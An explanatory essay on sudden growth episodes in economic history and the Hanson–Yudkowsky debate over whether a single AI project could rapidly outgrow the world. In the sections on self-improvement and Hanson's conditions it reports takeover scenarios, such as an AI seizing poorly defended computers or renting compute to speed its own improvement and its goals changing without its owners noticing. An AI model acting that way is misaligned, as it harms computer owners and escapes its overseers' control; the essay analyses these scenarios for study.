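# What Makes Growth Suddenly Speed Up, and Could One Technology or Actor Outgrow the Rest of the World?

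## What is a sudden growth episode?

A sudden growth episode is a period in which something already growing, such as the output of the world economy, starts to grow many times faster and then continues at the new pace. Economists and historians study these episodes to learn why people today are so much richer and more numerous than their ancestors. More recently, people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in them too. Some expect AI to set off another episode, and some think a single project could outgrow the rest of the world.

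The usual list of episodes is short. Early humans spread across the planet from about two million years ago, and their numbers rose extremely slowly. Farming began around 10,000 years ago and brought faster growth, though still slow by modern standards. The industrial revolution began a little over 200 years ago and brought by far the fastest growth yet. Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, divides economic history at roughly these dates, and the economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, calls the three eras "hunting", "farming" and "industry". The industrial revolution took several generations, so it was sudden only compared with the farming era, when the economy took most of a thousand years to double by Hanson's estimate.

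### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises in a given time, usually a year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and one growing at 7% doubles in about ten. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of 3.7% a year (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Doubling times are easier to use for long stretches of history, because the early percentages are so small. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis of one long series of world output, the fastest growth rate is about 100,000 times the slowest.

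Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and every doubling takes equally long. Exponential growth can be very slow. A population that grows by 0.01% a year is growing exponentially, but it takes about 7,000 years to double. Other things grow by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Growth theorists assume that productivity, meaning what an economy gets out of given amounts of labour and capital, grows exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries and periods that it instead grows by the same amount each year.

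In super-exponential growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme form, in which doubling times shrink so quickly that the quantity would, in theory, become infinite in a finite time. The table shows four invented quantities that each start at 1 and take 60 years to double for the first time.

| Years taken to go from | Equal additions | Exponential | Super-exponential but not hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
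|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 to 4 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 to 8 | 240 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 to 16 | 480 | 60 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 960 | 60 | 12 | 3.75 |
| All five doublings | 1,860 | 300 | 137 | 116.25 |

In the hyperbolic column, each wait is half as long as the one before. The total never passes 120 years, however many doublings one adds, because each new wait uses up half of the time that remains. "Reaching infinity" means only that infinitely many doublings fit in before year 120. In the column to its left, the waits also shrink (60 years divided by two, by three, by four and so on), but their sum grows without limit. The quantity eventually passes every finite size but never reaches infinity. The two columns are identical over the first two doublings, which is a problem for historians, who have few early doublings to work with and can date them only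 roughly.

A single equation covers the exponential and hyperbolic cases. It sets the growth rate of a quantity of size *y* equal to *s* × *y*^*B*, where *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is 0, size has no effect on the growth rate, and growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the size doubles, as in the hyperbolic column. Values between 0 and 1 also take the quantity to infinity in a finite time, but the doubling times shrink less sharply, with each one 2^−*B* times as long as the one before. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* for world output since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, which would make each doubling about 68% as long as the last. In a reply to Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay sceptical of the hyperbolic pattern, Roodman argued that the important question is whether *B* is above 0, since any positive value implies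 infinite size at a finite date.

World population has followed more than one of these patterns. According to *News just in* (Hart, 2026), it took over 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach 2 billion in 1926, and only 48 to reach 4 billion in 1974. Growth over that period was super-exponential, since each doubling took less time than the last. The next doubling, to 8 billion in 2022, again took 48 years, and the growth rate is now falling.

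In 1960, while population growth was still speeding up, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. The exact date they printed in the journal *Science*, Friday 13 November, was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. The curve tracked world population fairly well until about 1993, then failed because people chose to have fewer children, which the equation didn't account for. When the date arrived, a little over 8 billion people were alive. If a fitted curve reaches infinity on some date, the pattern must break before then, but the curve doesn't show how.

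### A jump, a faster rate and a bigger share

People use words like "takeoff" and "explosion" for three different events: a one-off jump in level, a lasting rise in the rate of improvement, and a rise in one actor's share of the total. In an invented world, output doubles every 50 years, from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800. One country, Arden, starts with a tenth of the total. The table shows this series altered in three ways, with Arden's output in brackets.

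| | Start | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 150 | Arden's share in year 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 100 (10) | 200 (20) | 400 (40) | 800 (80) | 10% |
| Jump in level | 100 (10) | 300 (30) | 600 (60) | 1,200 (120) | 10% |
| Lasting rise in rate | 100 (10) | 200 (20) | 800 (80) | 3,200 (320) | 10% |
| Rise in Arden's share | 100 (10) | 200 (30) | 400 (90) | 800 (270) | 34% |

The jump could come from a better plough that reaches every farm before year 50 and raises every harvest by half. World output stays 50% higher than it would have been, but once the plough has spread, output goes back to doubling every 50 years. With a lasting rise in the growth rate, output is still on its old path in year 50 but doubles every 25 years from then on. By year 150 it is four times what it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. In the last row, world output stays on its old path throughout.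 Arden triples its output every 50 years by winning customers from its neighbours, which still grow, but more slowly. Arden could also have gained share without growing if everyone else had shrunk.

Output triples in the first 50 years after the plough is introduced, whereas it used to double in that time. Someone who looked only at those years would mistake this for an acceleration. Telling a one-time jump in output from a lasting change in its growth rate requires data from well after the event.

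Overall growth can also speed up as a fast-growing part of the economy gains share, because the growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares. An industry that doubles every year but makes up a thousandth of the economy adds a tenth of a percentage point to overall growth, too little to notice. At a tenth of the economy, it would add ten points. In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the apparent breaks in economic history happened this way, with a smaller group growing faster than the rest of the world until it made up a large part of the total.

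Hanson points out that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the size of the whole begins to limit them. A fast-growing part very rarely changes the economy so much that overall growth rises to match its own. A boom in one industry is therefore weak evidence that world economic growth is about to speed up.

### What the figures measure

For recent times, the usual measure of growth is output, the inflation-adjusted market value of everything an economy produces in a year. World output is called gross world product. Total output can rise because there are more people or because each person produces more, and one can happen without the other. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output has sped up greatly over 10,000 years, while income per person in the leading economies has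 grown at a constant rate for 150 years. In the United States, by Roodman's figures, income per person has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Whether growth is speeding up therefore depends a good deal on whether one measures total output or income per person, and over what period.

Output figures also miss much of the improvement in the quality and variety of goods. The economic historian Brad De Long, whose series of world output goes back a million years, allowed for this by adding an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000. Roodman left out the adjustment because goods had also improved before 1800 and he could not say by how much.

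For periods before modern records, researchers use population as a proxy for output. This follows Thomas Malthus's reasoning that when most people live near subsistence, better farming soon increases the population but makes people hardly any richer. Hanson accepts population as a fair proxy for most of history, but not for the past century or so, when wealth has grown faster than population.

The natural measure for a single technology is its performance or cost, such as the computing power that a dollar buys. Hanson cites estimates that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades, at a time when the world economy took about 15 years to double. But a product can get cheaper just because its materials did, with no improvement in how it is made. The spread of a technology needs to be considered separately because it has a ceiling. Once every household owns a refrigerator,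 adoption stops, even if refrigerators keep improving.

### Why the early figures are weak

Roodman puts world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. In a plainer account for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he explains that he multiplied 4 million people by $400 a year, the economist Angus Maddison's value for bare subsistence. The earliest output figures are thus population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. For many later dates, Roodman had estimates of population but not of income, and he filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that the two rose and fell together. He acknowledges that this assumption fails for the Black Death. Historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the plague, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. De Long's method gave a substantial rise in income per person between the years 1 and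 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall.

The population figures are shaky too. Many economists take them from the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978), which Maddison used extensively for the years before 1500. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones reached their numbers. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they gave figures back to 400 BCE. For about a third of all countries, they entered the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it "fits better" on the exponential curve they believed population had followed. Fitting a curve to such numbers may therefore just reproduce the curve they assumed.

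Roodman replies, in effect, that the available world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. But he adds that they are not independent, since authors copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He adopts error ranges from a historical database built for environmental research: 1% either way for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. He gives the most ancient figures a third as much weight as modern ones.

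Errors of this size distort growth rates more than levels. Suppose that world population was 400 million in 1500 and that the best guess for the year 1 is 200 million, which gives a doubling time of 1,500 years. If the true figure for the year 1 was 300 million, the doubling time was about 3,600 years, and if it was 133 million, about 950 years. An error of a factor of 1.5 in one estimate is enough to make growth appear to speed up or slow down. Garfinkel concludes that the premodern data are mostly "extremely unreliable", and traces one influential set of population estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

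Growth has accelerated, even allowing for any plausible error in the ancient figures. Roodman's series rises from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 2019. That is between 15 and 16 doublings in 12,000 years, or one about every 775 years on average, but the latest took 19 years. The totals cannot show why growth sped up or who was responsible. Hanson has argued that one actor could outgrow all others only if it had a far easier route to progress that the others lacked. Testing that claim requires knowing what makes growth speed up and whether the speed-up can be confined to a single country, firm or machine.

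## Why would one actor need a far easier route to outgrow everyone else?

Hanson expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly every mental task, and he thinks the world economy could then double every few months instead of every fifteen years or so. But he doubts there will be a local explosion, or "foom", in which one small project takes over the world within weeks. In *Foom Update* he describes this as a system improving itself until it is more capable than all humans and all other computers combined. The rest of the world is also trying to improve, so such a project would have to progress much faster than everyone else put together. Hanson has been asking since 2008 what could give it that advantage.

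### UberTool and the computer mouse

The question comes from a late 2008 debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they both wrote for. Thousands of readers followed the debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, seeking investors. Tools can sometimes improve each other in a circle, as when better lathes make better engines, which drive better lathes. UberTool has found a promising circle and plans to keep its main improvements to itself, using each generation of tools to build the next. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly,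 and that no more than three in human history had a lasting effect on world growth.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he had the right idea years before almost anyone else and skilled people to pursue it. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this is because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

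Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Recursion, Magic* that the computer mouse did not let its inventor, Douglas Engelbart, outgrow everyone else because it did little to speed up further improvements to computers. A computer made people perhaps 10% better at some problems, and people still did most of the work of improving computers. Others could also use Engelbart's ideas freely. If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, Yudkowsky wrote, there might have been "a situation on our hands".

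Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. But Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10%.

### Feedback that everyone shares

Hanson restated his case in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one of Bostrom's charts, the ability of a single machine climbs past two flat lines, one for an individual human with the usual tools and one for humanity as a whole. Hanson objected that the flat lines imply the rest of the world hardly improves during the climb and learns nothing from the project. That is reasonable if the climb takes a few weeks, but whether it could happen that fast is the point in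 dispute.

A project that starts small can overtake the rest of the world only by growing faster than it does. But everyone else is already innovating as well as they can and looking for better ways to do it. Feedback loops don't give the project an advantage if everyone has them. Suppose better software makes it easier to write software. If the effect is nearly as strong outside the project as inside it, all software improves faster and the project stays about as far ahead or behind as it was.

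An innovator usually sells access to an improvement and uses the revenue to fund the next one. If the project keeps its improvements secret and sells nothing, it has only its starting resources to draw on, and it loses the corrections and additions that outside users would have made. Yudkowsky suggested a way to avoid part of this problem. An AI could do paid work for outsiders without revealing its methods, using only half of its rented computing power to earn the rent. Outsiders still couldn't help improve methods they never see.

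That leaves an easier route, one that yields far more progress for the same effort and that others lack. Hanson thinks a small project is unlikely to find one, because he regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, using many separate abilities that each need improving. He compares the opposing view to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry alone, then waves it about in the city square and orders everyone to bow down. Real industry took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. The analogy fits an AI project only if intelligence, like industry, depends on many separate parts rather than one that a single project could build.

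### How many doublings it takes

If an actor produces 0.1% of world output, the rest of the world produces 999 times as much. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the actor's output must double about ten times relative to everyone else's to match it. If the actor's output quadruples while everyone else's doubles, that counts as one relative doubling. At one relative doubling a year, the actor catches up in about ten years. To catch up in four weeks, it needs one every 2.8 days.

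Most small projects would start with much less than 0.1% of world output. A millionth of world output in 2019 was about $74 million in 1990 dollars, by Roodman's figure. A project of that size would have to double relative to the rest of the world about twenty times, or once every 34 hours for four weeks.

The first actor's rise is also hard to anticipate. After five of its ten doublings, it has only 3% of world output. Its share is 11% after seven, 34% after nine and 51% after ten.

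The next table gives the waiting time for an actor that starts at 0.1%, under different growth rates.

| Actor's output doubles every | Rest of the world's output doubles every | Years until they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 15 years | Never |
| 7.5 years | 15 years | 149 |
| 1 year | 15 years | 10.7 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 20 |
| 1 year | 1 year | Never |

An actor that grows at twice the world's usual rate, as in the second row, would be remarkably successful but would still need a century and a half to outgrow everyone else. In the fourth row, the rest of the world has copied part of the actor's method, and the wait nearly doubles. In the last row, everyone has copied all of it, so after ten years world output is about a thousand times larger and the actor's share is still 0.1%.

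The table covers only actors that win by growing. An actor with a decisive weapon might conquer a much larger economy, and one that steals gains share without producing anything. Either could need far fewer doublings, but would still need some ability that the rest of the world could not match in time.

### Five conditions

Hanson's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) argues that single breakthroughs have rarely changed everything at once, even in periods of rapid progress such as the industrial revolution. For foom, he writes, an AI would have to find a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method, works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps working over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An actor that starts at 0.1% of the world total needs about three of these, and one that starts at a millionth needs six. In another essay that year, Hanson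 added that the project must stop its rivals from using the new method while it grows. The arithmetic implies a fifth condition, that the method must not depend on things that arrive slowly from outside, such as new chips or the results of experiments.

| What the new route must do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Improve things far faster than other methods do | The actor gains share slowly, and others have decades to respond |
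| Work across many kinds of task | The actor may dominate one industry, then slows as it fills that market |
| Keep working over many orders of magnitude | Output jumps once, then grows at the old pace |
| Stay out of rivals' hands | Everyone speeds up, and shares change little |
| Avoid waiting for slow outside inputs | The slowest input sets the pace |

Hanson says the growing system would also have to manage its own enormous internal coordination problems, which is a real obstacle for anything that becomes a thousand times larger. He adds that it would have to act on goals of its own, and that those goals would have to change radically without its owners noticing. The requirements about goals concern whether the winner would be dangerous rather than whether it could win, because an obedient machine could outgrow the world on its owner's behalf.

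In the Quillette essay, Hanson puts the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1%. He argues that very large single advances are rare, and so are advances that improve abilities broadly and powerful methods that one project keeps secret for long. An advance with all of these features should be rarer still, but how much rarer depends on whether the conditions tend to be met together. If each of the five conditions had a one-in-five chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about one in 3,000. It could be as high as one in five if one discovery would satisfy every condition, and a deep discovery about how to learn might be fast, broad and long-lasting for the same reason. Supporting Hanson's low figure therefore requires evidence about whether these features tend to occur together, as well as how often each occurs.

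### A system that rewrites its own method

Yudkowsky thinks an AI could improve itself in a way that no earlier innovator could. He describes natural selection and human thought as processes that search a vast number of bad designs for the rare good ones. Both have produced better and better designs while hardly changing themselves. Selection produced the cat, but its own workings stayed simple and improved so rarely that biologists date whole epochs of life from the improvements, such as sexual reproduction. People built modern science with much the same brains as the first farmers had.

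An AI that understood its own code could rewrite it, including the method it uses to search for improvements. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next. This bears on Hanson's point about shared feedback, because human competitors cannot rewrite their brains and so could not use this loop, though rival AI systems could. By this argument, AI would have an advantage over people, but one AI project would have an advantage over the others only if it started the loop first and stayed ahead.

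Yudkowsky expected the improvement to come in leaps. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, also from 2008, describes how one advance can set off a chain of different ones. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Farming also produced the surpluses and cities that let some people spend their lives on one subject. Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Programmers with such an insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those without it. But the chain from farming to writing took thousands of years and involved many groups of people, so it is poor evidence that one group can keep a whole chain of advances to itself, even though it is good evidence that one invention can lead to others.

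Yudkowsky also admitted that a program's ability to rewrite itself is not enough. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to new ones, and even with Lenat's help it got no further. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight and was searching more or less blindly.

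Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving system would either stall or speed up enormously, and would be very unlikely to settle at a pace that humans find comfortable. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how a stalled system might restart. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a large number. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement runs on the larger system. The human brain, by comparison, took about five million years to grow fivefold.

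This answers the worry about slow outside inputs only for computing power, and only if there is a large stock of it for the AI to seize or rent. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could calculate the course of such a takeoff, and a reader called Phil raised the more general difficulty that, in that case, nobody could rule out a slow one either. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the asteroid Apophis. One can estimate the size of the "keyhole" it must pass through to hit Earth without knowing exactly where it will go, and he thought the range of speeds humans could keep up with was similarly small. That is fair if the possible speeds are spread very widely. But people do the early work on any AI, using human laboratories and factories, so its first stages are tied to the pace at which people work.

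### Bostrom on effort and difficulty

Bostrom's book gives the case for a fast takeoff as an equation. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to that chapter for a reading group, sets it out as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise once an AI reaches human level, because the achievement will attract money and researchers. He expects it to rise again after the crossover, his term for the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Recalcitrance might fall at the same time. Programmers might find a last missing insight when everything else is already in place, the AI might learn quickly by reading the whole internet, or its owners might buy more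 hardware. Bostrom thinks a takeoff is more likely to last minutes, days, months or years than decades.

Grace doubts that these easy gains would still be available. If text from the internet and extra hardware are cheap and useful, developers will have used them on the way to human level. She also thinks that Bostrom gives too little reason to expect the crossover soon, and uses Google to show how far away it can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of their working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would be strong only if Google's products did a large part of the work of running Google.

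Success attracts money, and Grace looked at whether money speeds up progress in renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis. She found surprisingly little relation between the funding and the measures of progress, some of which followed an almost straight line through the boom. She presented this as a quick look at one field.

The equation describes a single system and has no term for the rest of the world. Bostrom uses head starts to argue from a fast takeoff to a single winner. He expects the gaps between leading projects to resemble the years or decades between one country's first nuclear weapon or large rocket and the next country's. The advantage of a head start depends on the growth rate. A project that doubles every 2.8 days and starts four weeks before an equally fast rival will be about a thousand times larger, and it needs to keep its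 secret only for those four weeks. The same head start gives a project that doubles every year a lead of only about 5%. Speed and secrecy can therefore partly substitute for each other, and a fast enough route might win even if it was sure to leak within months. Hanson replies that projects of the size that built bombs and rockets could not produce nearly enough innovation to find such a route.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, focuses on how difficult it is for a system to improve its own intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant while the system puts part of its growing ability into improving itself, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in step with intelligence, growth is roughly linear and there is no explosion. To find out which is more likely, Benthall looks at prediction, an ability that almost any plan requires. A system can improve its calculations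 until they are perfectly accurate and speed them up to the limit of its hardware. Beyond that it needs better hardware or better data, and both come from outside. These limits explain why the last of the five conditions is included. But they may lie far above human ability, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far, so the argument doesn't show that the condition fails.

### Can past eras say anything about the next one?

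Much of Hanson's confidence comes from concepts that economists have tested on many cases of growth, and from his reading of the past as a series of steady eras with rare jumps between them. Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong kind of evidence. Past records are a good guide when the new case resembles the old ones, as when a builder estimates how late the next house will be, but not when the causes change. The long, steady improvement in computer chips depended on engineers who thought at human speed. If minds a million times faster replaced them, Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up, whatever the old trend had been.

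*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a response to one of Hanson's 2023 essays, uses the example of a bomb to argue against judging a sudden change by the pace of past economic transitions. If we wanted to know whether a 100-megaton explosion over New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would work out the effects of the blast. Nobody would object that earlier transitions in the world economy took years and this one would take minutes. Hanson replied to critics who argue this way that they offered no other basis for estimating the speed of change, and that a scenario isn't likely just because it is logically possible.

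The critics are right that a trend alone cannot rule out a new cause, and Hanson partly agrees. In 2008 he estimated a 25–50% chance that his series of eras would not continue as before. But the comparison with the bomb also favours him, since physicists understand explosions well enough to calculate their effects, and nobody has a comparable theory of self-improving machines. His question about shares doesn't depend on the trend, because however fast the next era grows, one actor outgrows the rest only if the rest cannot grow as fast. History matters more for his claim that such a situation is very improbable, because he bases that claim on how rare such situations have been.

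### The exception for brain emulations

Hanson allows that one technology, brain emulation, might arrive suddenly. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Its makers would copy what evolution had already built, without needing to understand intelligence or build each ability separately. In Hanson's words, they might "move a lot of intelligence at once from humans to machines".

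He points out that a nearly working emulation isn't very useful. Most half-finished software still does something, so its makers can sell it, and rivals can see what is possible and catch up. A brain model with a few errors in how its cells behave might produce only noise. The project could go from worthless to enormously valuable with its last corrections, and then make as many copies as its computers could run. This is a reason to expect a jump, but to outgrow the world, the project would still have to keep rivals from finishing their own emulations and find enough hardware to run the copies.

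Yudkowsky suspects that general intelligence also has a threshold, and he takes the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a slight hint of one. The two species share about 95% of their DNA and have brains of similar layout, but only humans build cities. He compares this to a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear, though he says the gap could also be the sum of many small changes. Hanson attributes the gap to culture. In his view, human brains differ from those of other primates just enough for people to pass on what they learn, and this knowledge then accumulated across whole populations. If he is right, the gap is a reason to expect more from large communities than from lone inventors.

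### What history can test

The share arithmetic is true of any actor in any period, so no evidence can overturn it, but most of what Hanson adds is a claim about the past that could be wrong. Historians can check how quickly new methods spread from the places that first had them, and whether those places ended up with most of the gains. Records of prices and performance can show whether a technology ever began to improve many times faster and kept up the new pace. Hanson grants that, in a sense, a single underlying innovation probably lay behind each of the three great accelerations (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), but he claims that large parts of the world of the time then sped up together.

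Evidence of this kind helps us judge how rare each condition is and whether several tend to occur together. It is much less useful for judging Yudkowsky's central premise, since no human society has been able to redesign its inventors' minds. The closest evidence comes from programs that improve parts of themselves, such as EURISKO, and from AI systems that help with AI research.

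## Has world growth moved in steps or sped up all along?

Hanson reads history as a few long eras of steady growth with rare jumps between them, which is part of why he doubts a local explosion. Other economists see one long acceleration, in which farming and industry were stretches that went faster than usual. If growth moved in steps, something rare set off each one, and it makes sense to ask who had it first. A continuous acceleration may not need such a trigger, because a growing number of people with ideas may be enough to explain it.

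### Hanson's three growth modes

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, covering two million years up to 2000. Most came from De Long. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson added two population estimates he chose himself, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. He found that three growth modes, meaning long periods in which the world economy grows at one roughly steady rate, were together enough to reproduce the series.

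| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest component | Doublings of world output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

By this estimate, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson also tried a simple sum of exponentials, which fitted almost as well, with an error of 1.8%, but needed four of them. The extra one doubled every 58 years, dominated from 1730 to 1903 and matched no obvious era.

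The comparison with the hyperbola favors the modes because Hanson could adjust eight numbers to fit them (three doubling times, three starting sizes and two that set how sharply the modes change over), whereas a simple hyperbola has at most three. The estimates are also far less accurate than 1.7%. Those for the farming era come largely from McEvedy and Jones, who assumed an exponential curve, so part of the era's steady growth may come from that assumption.

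The estimate for the hunting mode rests on even less evidence. Roodman checked the source for the half-million estimate and found that its own figures for inhabited area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than the 4 million usually given for 10,000 BCE, so the population would not have grown during the hunting era. The older guesses that Hanson had rejected, from 125,000 people in 1 million BCE to 3.3 million in 25,000 BCE, imply a doubling about every 200,000 years, which is close to Hanson's own result. This agreement gives his result some support, but both figures come from small sets of guesses.

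### How one mode gives way to another

To join the modes, Hanson used a formula that economists normally apply to inputs such as labour and machinery:

*C*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the old mode's component, *y* is the new one's, and *C* is world output. If *a* is 1, output is the sum of the two components. If *a* is very large, output equals whichever component is larger, and growth switches to the new rate at once. As *a* approaches 0, the switch becomes arbitrarily slow. Output's growth rate is the average of the components' growth rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. The table shows how much weight the new mode gets.

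| New component compared with the old | 1/1,000 | 1/10 | Equal | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2.4 (farming) | 0% | 0.4% | 50% | 99.6% | 100% |
| *a* = 1 (addition) | 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| *a* = 0.094 (industry) | 34% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 66% |

The best fit for farming was 2.4, which means that farming mostly replaced hunting. Farming hardly affected overall growth until it was nearly as large as hunting, and then it dominated it. Hanson finds this plausible because the two competed for the same land and labour. In the formula, farming's weight rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, which is fewer than three of farming's doubling times.

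The best fit for industry was 0.094, which means that industry built on farming. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry's inventions improved farms. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or nearly seventy of industry's doubling times. Because this rise is so slow, Hanson could find a mode that doubles every 6.3 years in an economy that was doubling about every 15 years.

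The components are not measurable shares of the economy. With *a* at 0.094, two components of size 1 combine into a total of about 1,600, because each is worth little without the other. Hanson notes that if industry overtakes farming only in 2020, much of what we call industry must belong to the "old" mode.

Hanson describes a change of mode as the rare case in which a fast-growing part of the economy keeps its pace until overall growth rises to match. If so, that part should already be growing at the new rate while the overall economy is still growing slowly. His candidate for the part that led to industrial growth is science. From about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while the world economy took about a century to double. He tentatively suggests that the new element was a network of specialists who exchanged knowledge by subject. Before that, seeds and tools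 had spread mainly from neighbour to neighbour.

This leaves the question of why the economy didn't grow faster sooner. The simplest answer Hanson considers is that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A journal, for instance, needs enough specialists to write for it and read it. In a variant of this idea, a larger economy has more chances to discover the next mode, so the exact date depends on luck but the discovery tends to come at about the same economic size.

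A minimum scale also deals with an oddity that Roodman points out. Taken literally, the formula implies that industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, in amounts too small to notice. If the mode could start only above some threshold, the formula describes only the part of its growth that shows up in the data. The threshold also matters for lone actors, because if it applies to the whole connected economy, many groups come within reach of the new mode at about the same time, although one may still get there first.

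### One long acceleration

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for accelerating growth that doesn't require separate modes. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. Better ideas let the same land feed more people, who then have still more ideas. Kremer usually assumed that income per person stayed fixed near subsistence, so all progress went into increasing the population. The population's growth rate then rises with its size. Using population estimates from a million years ago to 1960, he put *B*, the exponent that sets how strongly size affects the growth rate, at 1.22, which means that doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3.

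In his account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth has sped up from fourfold to ninefold per generation, though nothing new has entered the economy. The speed-up would not happen if technology did not improve.

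Real history is much bumpier than this, so Roodman built random shocks into his model. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and the new size affects all later growth. He ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE many times. In one simulated history, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The actual record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs. If growth works this way, the date of a takeoff depends largely on chance, and one could call any lucky period a revolution.

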